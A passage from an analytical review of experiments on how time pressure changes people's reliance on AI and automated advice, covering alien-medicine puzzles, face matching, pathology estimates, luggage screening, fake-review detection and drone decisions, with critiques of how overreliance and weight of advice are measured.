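Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who began without a timer worked slowly in that first shift but, after one shift with a timer, went through their next untimed shift almost as fast as if they were still being timed. Those who began with a timer seem to have worked quickly throughout. The experiment therefore largely compared people hurrying with a timer to people hurrying without one.

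Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into those who relied more on the AI and those who relied less, and tried to predict from the first shift which group each person would be in later. The prediction worked only when the first shift had a timer, a further sign that the timer may have changed how people approached the task.

This explanation deserves some suspicion because the researchers proposed it after a disappointing result, but it can be tested. If habits formed while hurrying had hidden the effect, it should appear when separate groups of people work with and without timers. Swaroop and colleagues ran that experiment with 316 new participants, each of whom worked for a single 20-minute block. With the AI-first display, overreliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them (p = 0.008).

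Comparing the two experiments makes the explanation more convincing. People who had the timers and the AI-first display performed almost the same in both, taking 39 and 41 seconds per puzzle and accepting 56% and 59% of the AI's flawed answers. People without timers took 48 seconds in the first experiment and 76 in the second, and accepted 51% and 41% of the flawed answers. The effect was larger in the second experiment mainly because its untimed group had never been hurried.

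Experiments that switch time pressure on and off for the same person may therefore understate its effect. The effect may also be harder to undo than to impose, since people did not return to the slower way of working when the time pressure was removed, at least not within 20 minutes. Swaroop and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that people learn a quick method and keep it, even if it makes them less accurate.

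### What the 18-point rise consists of

Swaroop and colleagues define overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best, which is broader than accepting wrong answers. For example, if the AI recommends vitamins and they are the second-best treatment, someone who checks that they would work and prescribes them earns half a point but still counts as overreliant.

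Later data suggest that distinguishing second-best answers from wrong ones matters a good deal. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, used the same puzzles with timers for everyone and reported the two kinds of error separately. The half of participants who relied less on the AI accepted 58% of second-best answers but only 22% of wrong ones. They seem to have checked the recommendation and then stopped without looking for a better one.

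Stopping there makes sense for a participant who wants to earn points. A recommended medicine that works has a one in four chance of being only the second-best (20 out of every 80 working recommendations). Searching further would gain half a point in those cases, or an eighth of a point on average. People with the AI-first display and timers earned 0.74 points every 41 seconds, so they earned an eighth of a point in about seven seconds. They did better by moving on to the next alien unless they could go through the remaining medicines in that time.

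The measure also includes coincidences, in which people chose the same medicine as the AI on their own. In the pilot, people with the answer-first display never switched to a second-best or wrong recommendation, yet their overreliance rate was 14%. They must have chosen the same medicine before the AI's advice appeared. Time pressure presumably makes such matches more common, because rushed people will more often settle for the second-best medicine by themselves. Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often people without an AI chose the medicine it would have recommended, so readers cannot subtract the coincidences from the 18 points.

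With the answer-first display, overreliance rose from 36% to 44% under time pressure, compared with an 18-point rise with the AI-first display. Chance could easily have produced this 10-point difference between the rises, because each group had fewer than 50 people and the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points. Overreliance was significantly higher with the AI-first display than with the answer-first display under time pressure, and the displays did not differ significantly without timers, but these two results don't show that the timers had a bigger effect on one display than on the other.

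*Offloading Score* lists this work as part of the "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. The second experiment supports that claim for the AI-first display. But the 18-point increase it found includes wrong answers, adequate answers and coincidences, so it should not be read as the rise in blind acceptance of AI errors.

### What the rise cost

Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points with the AI-first display, but the average score per puzzle fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The AI's answer was flawed on 40% of puzzles, so the extra acceptances affected only about 7 puzzles in every 100. Replacing a perfect answer with a wrong one on all of those puzzles would lower the average score by 0.07. Replacing it with a second-best answer would lower the score by 0.036, which is close to the actual drop of 0.03.

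Meanwhile, the time per puzzle almost halved. Dividing 20 minutes by the average time per puzzle and multiplying by the average score roughly estimates the points people earned in each group.

| Display | Timers | Overreliance | Score per puzzle | Seconds per puzzle | Points in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Off | – | 0.66 | 86 | 9.2 |
| No AI | On | – | 0.51 | 44 | 13.9 |
| AI-first | Off | 41% | 0.77 | 76 | 12.2 |
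| AI-first | On | 59% | 0.74 | 41 | 21.7 |
| Answer-first | Off | 36% | 0.79 | 79 | 12.0 |
| Answer-first | On | 44% | 0.76 | 55 | 16.6 |

The group that was most "overreliant" by this count did best by a wide margin. Its members scored 0.74 per puzzle, compared with 0.51 for people with timers who worked alone. Accepting every AI recommendation would have given them the AI's own score of 0.70, so they were still adding something to its answers.

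However, the number of points earned in 20 minutes is a poor measure of judgement. A person who accepted every recommendation after five seconds would get through 240 puzzles and earn 168 points, far more than anyone who thought about them. The measure also doesn't penalise wrong answers, although in medicine prescribing the wrong drug can be worse than prescribing none.

If missed points also do harm, whether hurrying was worthwhile depends on how much harm they do. With the AI-first display, the timers raised the points earned from 12.2 to 21.7 and the points missed from about 3.6 to 7.6. Hurrying therefore added 9.5 earned points and about 4 missed ones, which was worthwhile unless a missed point did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as an earned point did good. For people without an AI, the timers added 4.7 earned points and 8.6 missed ones, so hurrying was worthwhile only if a missed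 point did no more than about half as much harm as an earned point did good.

On these figures, people relied on the AI more when they were rushed, and it prevented most of the drop in scores that rushing caused among people working alone. That fits reasonable deference well. Without timers, people alone scored almost as well as the AI (0.66 against 0.70), but with timers they scored far worse, so they had good reason to rely on it.

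The unaided scores are the weakest part of this comparison. Swaroop and colleagues assigned half as many people to the groups without an AI as to the others, so each of these groups had only about 20 people. In the first experiment, unaided people scored 0.58 in untimed shifts and 0.59 in timed ones, so their scores did not fall. Carried-over habits might explain that too, since both figures are low, but the size of the drop from 0.66 to 0.51 remains uncertain.

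*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, concludes from these experiments that the AI-first display may be the better choice for urgent decisions, because it was faster under time pressure at similar accuracy. The table supports this unless a missed point does more than about twice as much harm as an earned point does good, as is often the case in an emergency room. The answer-first display is then better, even under time pressure.

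### Help that appears only sometimes

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that people follow an AI's advice more readily when they see it on only some cases. They named this the scarcity effect.

The 1,096 participants each estimated the risk that 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. In about a third of cases, chosen at random, one group saw an algorithm's estimate after giving their own. Some members of this group happened to see the advice more often than others, and those who saw it less often gave it more weight. The frequency of advice had a correlation of −0.29 with how far people moved towards it and −0.23 with how often they adopted it exactly. These correlations are modest, accounting for between 5% and 8% of the variation between people. But because chance decided who saw more advice, differences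 in personality or skill cannot easily explain them.

The contrast with people who always saw the advice was much larger. When the advice differed from their first answer, these people adopted it exactly in 31% of cases, compared with 68% in the group with random advice. Noti and Chen warn that scarcity may not be the only reason for this gap. They guess that people get used to constant advice and stop paying attention to it, while rare advice seems more valuable. They did not test this.

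Swaroop and colleagues looked for the same effect among the participants who received a random mixture of help, who saw the AI's recommendation first on only a third of the puzzles. Without timers, these participants accepted significantly more flawed recommendations on those puzzles than people who saw the AI's answer first every time (p = 0.001), but with timers they did not.

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure had already raised reliance and that scarcity added nothing further. They allow that a weaker version of the effect might survive under milder pressure. People with timers and a constant AI-first display still rejected about 40% of flawed recommendations, so there was plenty of room for reliance to increase, which makes the explanation less persuasive.

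The two experiments also do not agree well on this point. In the second, the mixed group's overall overreliance was 50% without timers and 44% with them. In the first, it was 59% without timers and 65% with them, and the 65% was higher than the 56% among people who always saw the AI's answer first under the same timers. That difference is within the range of chance, and carried-over habits complicate the first experiment. Still, the claim that scarcity stops mattering under time pressure rests on a non-significant result in one experiment, with fewer than 50 people in the mixed group. This is weak support for a plan to show an AI's advice only on selected cases in a workplace where people are in a hurry.

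## Experiments that measure how far people move from their own judgement

Experiments that show the AI's answer first don't record what people would have answered alone, so Swaroop and colleagues could not tell whether people who agreed with the AI were influenced by it or would have given the same answer anyway. Two other teams collected people's own answers before showing them the AI's, and both found that people moved more towards the AI's answers when time was short. But the time limits also made people's own answers worse, which changes the usual measures of reliance even if people are no more willing to follow the AI.

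### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people from an online panel whether two photographs showed the same person. The time pressure applied only to viewing. The photographs vanished after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer on a six-point scale from "definitely same" to "definitely different". They then saw a face recognition system's decision and gave a final answer without seeing the photographs again.

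Each person judged 78 pairs, 26 at each viewing time. The system was right on 92.3% of them, and the researchers told participants this in the instructions. The underlying software had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed its answer on the six pairs where it had come closest to the wrong decision. Each viewing time included two of these errors.

People find this task harder under time pressure even without an AI. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, found that performance deteriorated when people had a target of four seconds or less per pair. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, first answers were also less accurate under time pressure, as calculated from the averages they report.

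| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Trials on which people switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People switched their answers significantly more often after 2 seconds of viewing than after 10 (p = 0.005), nearly always towards the system's recommendation. Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased reliance on the system.

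### More disagreements to resolve

People have little reason to switch unless the system's answer differs from theirs. Because the system was nearly always right, its answer differed more often when people's first answers were worse, as they were after a short look. Someone who follows the system in exactly half of all disagreements will therefore switch more often after a short look than after a long one, even though their attitude to the system has not changed. Hua and colleagues point out that a short look gives people more opportunities to switch.

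If people and the system made their errors independently, a first answer given after 10 seconds would disagree with the system's on about 35% of trials. The person would be wrong and the system right on 30%, and the reverse would be true on 5%. After 2 seconds, they would disagree on about 39% of trials. Dividing the share of trials on which people switched by the share on which they disagreed with the system gives a rough estimate that people switched on 42% of disagreements at 10 seconds, 46% at 5 seconds and 45% at 2 seconds.

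If people had kept to the 42% rate after a 2-second look, they would have switched on 16.5% of trials. So more opportunity to switch accounts for about 1.7 points of the 2.9-point rise in switching, and greater readiness to follow the system accounts for the other 1.2.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because the researchers placed the system's errors on hard pairs. The numbers of switches imply that people's first answers on those six pairs were right only about 45% of the time. Correcting for this raises all three switching rates by roughly four points, but the gap between 2 and 10 seconds remains two to four points. Hua and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can count the actual disagreements instead of relying on these estimates.

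Some studies of AI advice guard against this problem. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested advice from several AIs at once, separately measures how often people switch and how often they end up right after an initial disagreement. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise an answer only if the AI had contradicted it. The author therefore checked that the treatment had not changed the accuracy or speed of first answers. If it had, the groups would have revised answers to different images. A limit on viewing time is very unlikely to pass that check, because it is meant to make the first answer harder.

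The small increase that remains need not come from hurry either. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people estimated how many people were in a photograph, and they gave advice more weight on hard questions than on easy ones. A face seen for 2 seconds is simply a harder question. In the face experiment, people switched on 30% of the trials where they had first guessed and on only 7% of those where they had felt sure. (Some of this is opportunity again, because guesses were wrong more often.)

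The experiment also did not limit the time for revising. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice, found that people who took longer to revise moved further towards the AI. The paper cautions that this may not be causal, since moving the slider itself takes time. Still, a deadline on the revision might have a quite different effect from a limit on how long people see the faces. Swaroop and colleagues timed both stages when they used their answer-first display, so their result cannot separate the two effects.

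### The system's errors

Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors after a shorter look. The drop in accuracy on the error pairs between the first and final answers was not significantly larger at 2 seconds than at 10 (p = 0.29). With only two errors per viewing time, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Opportunity works in the opposite direction when the system is wrong, because people can give up a right answer only if they had one, and fewer did after a short look. Similar falls in accuracy can therefore hide a much greater readiness to give way after the short look. Suppose that 50% of first answers to the error pairs are right after 10 seconds and 40% after 2 seconds. If people abandon 31% of their right answers after the 10-second look and 44% after the 2-second look, accuracy falls by about 16 points and about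 18 points respectively.

The starting accuracies in that example are invented, but the rates at which people gave way come from the experiment. Relative to its starting level, accuracy on the error pairs fell by 44.4% at 2 seconds, 45.3% at 5 seconds and 31.1% at 10 seconds. These percentages are a fairer comparison than the falls in percentage points, and they weakly support the original prediction. They are uncertain, however, because they come from six pairs of faces and only about 115 correct first answers at each viewing time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether time pressure increases the acceptance of errors or leaves it unchanged.

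By the same kind of estimate, people accepted nearly three-quarters of the system's errors overall. But in about three-quarters of those cases, they had already made the same mistake before seeing the system's answer. An experiment that showed the AI's answer first would have counted all the accepted errors as overreliance.

People in this experiment would have scored 92.3% instead of 78% to 80% if they had always accepted the system's decision. The system was right in 85% to 90% of the disagreements, while people were right only 74% of the time even when they felt sure of their first answer. Their main mistake was rejecting good advice, but they also could not easily tell good advice from bad. They gave way in about half of the disagreements where the system was right and about 40% of those where it was wrong. This is unsurprising, because they could no longer see the photographs to check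 their answers.

Reasonable deference can explain why people followed the system more after a short look, but following the system almost every time would have been reasonable at all three viewing times. Participants reported broadly similar confidence at each viewing time, so they may not have noticed how much their own judgement had suffered.

### An earlier version without a significant effect

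Hua and colleagues had already preregistered and run the experiment once with an easier set of faces. They report that those results pointed the same way but were not significant, despite a large sample. They suspected a ceiling effect, meaning that people did so well alone that the system could add little, so they chose harder faces and preregistered the experiment again. The significant rise in switching therefore comes from the second of two attempts.

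Hua's honours thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), describes an experiment that may be this earlier version or part of it. The 56 psychology students had the same three viewing times and a system with the same accuracy. Their first answers were right 84.5% of the time. They switched on 8.2% of trials at 2 seconds, 6.7% at 5 seconds and 7.1% at 10 seconds, but chance could easily produce these differences (p = 0.33).

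How often people had the chance to switch to the system's answer helps to explain this result too. At that level of accuracy, their first answers would differ from the system's on only about 21% of trials. The shorter viewing times did not significantly reduce overall accuracy, so the number of disagreements can't have changed much. However, 56 people are too few to rule out a small increase in readiness to follow the system.

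The thesis also tested whether asking for a first answer changes how people treat the system's errors. Of 148 people who matched faces without a time limit, half gave a first answer before seeing the system's decision and half saw the decision straight away. On the pairs the system got wrong, 64.5% of final answers were right in the first group and 68.2% in the second. Giving a first answer therefore did not seem to help people resist the errors, although the second group came from an earlier study and people were not randomly assigned to the groups.

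### Tumour cells under a countdown

Participants in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues answered in percentages, so the experiment can also show how far people move from their own judgement. They judged 20 images alone and again two weeks later with the AI, each time with the ten-second countdown on half of the images.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used a countdown to urge speed, but participants could still enter an estimate after it ended. The image and the AI's output blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed, which in effect limited viewing to about 7.5 seconds.

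The AI was a working cell detector that the researchers trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest. With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when there was one. As in the face experiment, the AI seems to have helped more under the countdown, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Participants always did the round with the AI second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

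Rosbach and colleagues measured the AI's influence in two ways. The normalised weight of advice, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). They also used a regression to predict the expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The AI's weight in the regression was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

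They interpret both increases as stronger anchoring under time pressure. However, they fitted the two regressions separately and report no test of the difference between 0.41 and 0.48. In two similar regressions on other subsets of the data, the AI's weight had a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. If the standard errors were about the same here, chance could produce a difference of 0.07 fairly often.

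### Movement that the AI did not cause

The normalised weight of advice ignores the direction in which people move:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Suppose an expert first says 30, the AI says 60, and two weeks later the expert ignores the AI and says 36. A 6-point difference between two occasions is not unusual, but the formula gives 6 / (24 + 6), or 0.20, as if the AI had moved her estimate a fifth of the way towards its own. If she says 24 instead, she has moved away from the AI and the ordinary weight of advice is −0.20, but the normalised weight is still positive, at 0.14. If the AI's estimate matches her first one, any change she makes gives a score of 0.5.

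Rosbach and colleagues chose this version because the ordinary weight can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and they acknowledge that it loses the direction of the change. This matters under time pressure because hurried estimates are less consistent. Suppose an expert always ignores an AI whose estimate is 30 points above her first one. If her second estimate lands 12 points above or below her first, she scores 0.31 on average. If a countdown increases that difference to 13.5 points, about the same proportional increase as in the experts' unaided error, she scores 0.34. This increase of 0.03 is half of the reported rise of 0.06, and it occurs without any influence from the AI. The actual share of the rise due to inconsistency could be larger or smaller, depending on how far apart the AI and the expert were on each image.

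An expert can also get a high weight just by looking at the image again. Suppose the true share is 20%, the expert first says 35% and the AI says 22%. Two weeks later she looks more carefully, ignores the AI and says 21%. Her normalised weight is 0.93 even though the AI didn't influence her, because her new answer and the AI's are both close to the truth.

This also makes it hard to tell whether the experts recognised good advice, as one result seems to suggest. The AI's estimate had a regression weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But an expert who corrects her own mistake will also land near the AI's estimate when it is right and far from it when it is wrong.

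Random movements up and down largely cancel out in the regression, which is an advantage over the normalised weight, but the problem of the fresh look remains. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the AI and the expert's first estimate each miss by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if the expert ignores the AI in the second round and makes entirely new errors, the regression will give the AI a weight of about 0.42, because the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate are both correlated with the true percentage. If a countdown makes the first estimates 13% less precise, as it did for unaided estimates here, the AI's weight rises to about 0.47.

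Those two numbers are uncomfortably close to the reported 0.41 and 0.48. The assumptions exaggerate the problem, because someone who misjudges an image once will often misjudge it the same way again. The high weight of the experts' own first estimates suggests that they repeated their errors, and the AI probably did influence many of their answers. But the AI's greater weight under the countdown could come partly or wholly from less reliable first estimates. To find out, researchers would need a control group that judges the images twice with no AI, both with and without a countdown.

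### Right answers that experts gave up

Experts abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 19 of the 280 assessments without the countdown and in 19 of the 280 with it.

The identical counts don't prove that the experts were equally resistant in both conditions, for the same reason as in the face experiment. If the experts had fewer right answers to lose under the countdown, 19 losses would be a larger share of the opportunities. Comparing their resistance would require a count of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

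The errors in these abandoned answers averaged 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent, but two groups of 19 answers are weak evidence for this. The errors varied so widely that the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, and Rosbach and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. Across all the images, the countdown added only half a point to the average error with the AI. The size of the error also does not affect the sequencing decision once an estimate is on the wrong side of the 25% threshold.

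### A wrong AI that agrees with a wrong expert

Counting how often experts abandon right answers leaves out every case in which the expert was wrong from the start. If the AI makes a similar mistake, the expert may take its agreement as a reason to stop looking. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation. Time pressure could make it more common by leading experts to give more wrong first answers for an AI to confirm.

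To study this, they selected cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were all wrong in the same direction, and the AI was within 15 points of the expert. In these 78 cases, the AI's estimate had a regression weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. In 139 other cases, the expert was also wrong both times but the AI was more than 15 points away, and the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close to their own view (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it was not).

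The selection of experts weakens this comparison. It keeps only experts who were still wrong at the end and, in the first group, only those whose error stayed in the same direction. An expert who saw the AI repeat her mistake but then corrected it is left out. The result therefore shows how experts combine the two estimates when they end up wrong, but not how often the AI's agreement causes them to end up wrong.

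Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias but report that it weakened it. Their evidence is that the final estimate's distance from the AI depended less on the first estimate's distance, with a coefficient of 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. But this coefficient is largely the weight of advice in another form. If people move a fraction w of the way towards the AI, 1 − w of the original distance remains, so the coefficients correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44. The apparent drop in confirmation bias is therefore the same increase in movement towards the AI that the other measures show, and it is weak evidence about false confirmation. The comparison between close and distant advice might be more informative, but they did not repeat it separately for estimates with and without the countdown.

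### Three papers about the same 28 people

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues first reported the experiment in a short paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). It contains the same 38 cases of experts abandoning a right answer, 19 in each condition, and *Stuck on Suggestions* describes itself as an extension of it. The paper on false confirmation does not give those counts but otherwise matches. In all three papers, 31 experts started and 28 finished, and they judged 20 images from the same three collections in sessions two weeks apart. The two longer papers also have identical tables of the participants' ages, genders and years of experience.

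Experts relied more on an AI under a countdown, with the normalised weight of advice rising from 0.49 to 0.55 in the two 2024 papers and from 0.48 to 0.54 in the later one. These are almost certainly two calculations from one dataset. All three papers use the same 560 pairs of estimates, so they are not independent evidence of the effect.

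## Experiments in which time pressure did not raise reliance

In the experiments described so far, people with less time usually moved closer to the AI's answer. In other experiments, they moved away from it, or they got worse at using advice but did not rely on it more. These differences seem to depend partly on which stage of the decision the researchers cut short.

### Less time to reconsider

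In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang asked people to solve spatial reasoning problems and estimate counts. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers separately limited the time before the first answer and the time for weighing the suggestion. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of time before the first answer depended on the task.

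A deadline on the revision therefore reduced reliance, as the adjustment model predicts when people start from their own answer. Suppose someone estimates that a picture contains 50 objects, the AI estimates 80, and she would settle on 65 with unlimited time. As in the earlier example, each step closes 20% of the remaining gap.

| Steps taken | Estimate if she starts from her own 50 | Weight of advice | Estimate if she starts from the AI's 80 | Weight of advice |
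|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 0.10 | 77.0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 0.24 | 72.7 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 63.4 | 0.45 | 66.6 | 0.55 |

The weights in the last column assume that she would have said 50 on her own. The order hardly matters when she has plenty of time, but when she has time for only one step, she nearly ignores the AI in one display and nearly copies it in the other.

Another, simpler explanation is that people can confirm an answer without any work but need time to find a reason to change it. Cao and colleagues also report that people generally stuck to their first responses, which fits both explanations.

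In this setting, people may rely less on the AI without checking it more. Someone who was right at first and has two seconds to revise will probably avoid the AI's error just by leaving her answer alone. If she was wrong at first, the same haste will make her reject good advice. People who use extra revision time to check the AI should accept more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, while people who just become more inclined to agree with it should accept more of both. Cao and colleagues' main finding is about how often people followed suggestions overall, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

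The varying effect of study time is easier to explain. If less study time makes first answers much worse on one task and barely worse on another, a reasonable person will defer more only on the task where their own answers suffered. Cao and colleagues add that people kept more control over the decision when the task engaged them more logically. Perhaps people are more likely to keep an answer they reasoned out, because they can remember their reasons, than a count they guessed.

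### Luggage screening with 4.5 or 9 seconds

Rieger and Manzey (2022) reported two luggage-screening experiments in which participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. They worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. The aid's advice came before the inspection in the first experiment and after it in the second.

The shorter time limit hurt performance both with and without an aid when the advice came first, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards. It did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

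These results are about accuracy, but a simple model shows what they might imply about reliance. Suppose a screener follows the aid on some bags and judges the rest herself. The aid is right on 90% of bags, and the shorter limit cuts her own accuracy from 85% to 75%. If she follows the aid on 30% of bags under both limits, her accuracy with the aid falls from 86.5% to 79.5%, a drop of 7 points compared with 10 without the aid. It would fall by the full 10 points only if she followed the aid less when hurried, on just 10% of bags. It would not fall at all if she followed the aid on about 77% of bags when hurried.

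On this model, there is no hint of greater reliance under time pressure in the experiment with advice first, but a strong hint in the one with advice afterwards. However, failing to detect a difference between two drops in performance doesn't prove that they were equal. It is also odd that the less reliable aid gave as much protection as the more reliable one in the second experiment. Greater reliance would explain this only if the less reliable aid was still more accurate than a hurried screener.

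Later papers summarise this research in different ways. Hua and colleagues cite luggage-screening work as evidence that people rely more on automation under time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) write in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that time pressure hurt the performance of Rieger and Manzey's participants with or without the aid, and that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. But high agreement does not show that time pressure raised it, because people can agree with many wrong recommendations at 9 seconds as well as at 4.5.

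### How much of the bag people searched

An earlier experiment from the same research group also recorded how much of each image people looked at. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds and then turned grey, and participants uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse. In half of the trials, an aid first indicated whether the bag contained a gun or a knife.

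The movable window showed about 6% of the image, so viewing the whole bag would take about 16 positions. That allows 0.3 seconds per position under the short limit and 0.6 seconds under the long one. Under the short limit, people uncovered less of the image when the bag contained no weapon, and they were worse at detecting weapons.

Hua and colleagues describe a medical search experiment in which people with an aid searched less under higher time pressure, and they interpret this as greater reliance. But a five-second limit would reduce searching even without an aid, so their interpretation holds only if the limit reduced searching more with the aid than without it.

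Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people relied more on the aid when they had less time. In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms but missed only one of 30 weapons, so people who followed it more should have missed fewer weapons. Yet the researchers conclude that time pressure increased the risk of missing weapons even with the aid, which makes their finding on reliance more convincing. However, some of the misses may have come from people running out of time, because a trial without a response counted as "no weapon".

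The aid was right on 85% of bags and made people's performance worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its limited reliability. If people could still match the aid's accuracy in five seconds, they had no good reason to defer to it more.

### Accepting less good advice and more bad advice

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online participants whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes:

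- 50 cents for each right answer.
- The same bonus, with a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- The 50-cent bonus only if the right answer came within 30 seconds, with a timer that ran into negative numbers afterwards.

Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw either the words that had influenced that answer, highlighted by a tool called LIME, or a short explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for whichever answer the AI had given, so wrong answers came with arguments too.

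Under the time limit, people shown ChatGPT's explanations were less likely to correct a wrong first answer when the AI gave the right one (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). They were also less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong (p = 0.009). Both rates fell for people shown highlighted words, but not significantly. Without explanations, time pressure had little effect on how often people took correct advice and made them somewhat less likely to resist wrong advice.

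In signal detection terms, hurried participants in Haduong and Smith's experiment became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Haduong and Smith write that these participants relied heavily on the AI, and one did report just going along with it. But if participants had generally become more willing to follow the AI, they would also have accepted more of its right answers, and they accepted fewer.

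For example, suppose that when an AI disagrees with people, they accept 45% of its right advice and 25% of its wrong advice without a time limit, and 40% and 30% with a time limit. If the AI is right in half of the disagreements, people switch to its answer 35% of the time in both conditions. But d′, which measures how well they distinguish right advice from wrong, falls from about 0.55 to 0.27 under the time limit.

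The explanations may matter because they take time to read. Without extra pressure, ChatGPT's explanations helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but the time limit cancelled this benefit. Perhaps only people who read carefully found the arguments for wrong answers less convincing. Participants averaged 20 seconds per review under the time limit and 30 seconds without it, so they hurried more than the bonus required.

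The task is a poor test of whether time pressure stops people from catching errors, because they could hardly catch them even with plenty of time. In earlier research, people judged these reviews correctly only 55% of the time. Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half, although it was right on 86% of the wider test set. Because people's first answers were also close to chance, each person had only about two opportunities per scheme to accept useful advice and two to resist harmful advice.

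The penalty for wrong answers offers a useful comparison. It made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their overall performance hardly changed. Extra time does little when people don't know what to look for. (The accuracy figures themselves need caution. One table in the paper gives identical figures for all three explanation groups, although the text reports that ChatGPT's explanations significantly raised accuracy.)

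### Drone attacks decided in 4 or 15 seconds

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to increase overreliance in military decisions. They asked 36 cadets and officers in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios had an obvious answer, while others set a military gain against a risk to civilians. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds, with or without an AI recommendation. Any recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario.

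Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. This difference between types of scenario is the only effect on attack rates that Salatino and colleagues report.

The attack rate doesn't show whether reliance stayed the same, because it doesn't measure agreement with the AI. If the AI recommended attacking in 60% of the difficult scenarios, people could follow it every time and the rate would still be 60%. In the clear scenarios, people were so close to always or never attacking that advice could hardly change the rate. To test their hypothesis, the researchers would need to report how often people followed right and wrong recommendations under each time limit.

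Participants also rated their responsibility for each decision on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 69 with the AI and 75 without it. It was 71 under the short time limit and 73 under the long one. Salatino and colleagues take the lower rating under the short limit as support for the idea that haste may lead to overreliance. But they report that result for decisions with and without the AI combined, so people may feel less responsible for anything they decide in four seconds.

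### An early finding that haste helps

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid clearly more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. The researchers saw this as potentially beneficial. It improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed performance when the aid was not.

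Suppose time pressure leads people to follow the aid on an extra 10% of cases, which they would otherwise have judged with 65% accuracy. If the aid is right 95% of the time, their overall accuracy rises by 3 points. If it is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls by half a point. Whether the same behavior is a mistake depends only on the quality of the advice.

Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, presumably because people who can quickly spot a target themselves gain little from following the aid.

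Another follow-up, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), tested whether the habit lasts. The 72 students completed two sessions, each with or without time pressure, using an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who began under pressure kept complying with the aid in the second session even when they had more time to overrule it, and they performed just as well. Swaroop and colleagues found a similar habit, but it was harder to justify because their AI was much less accurate.

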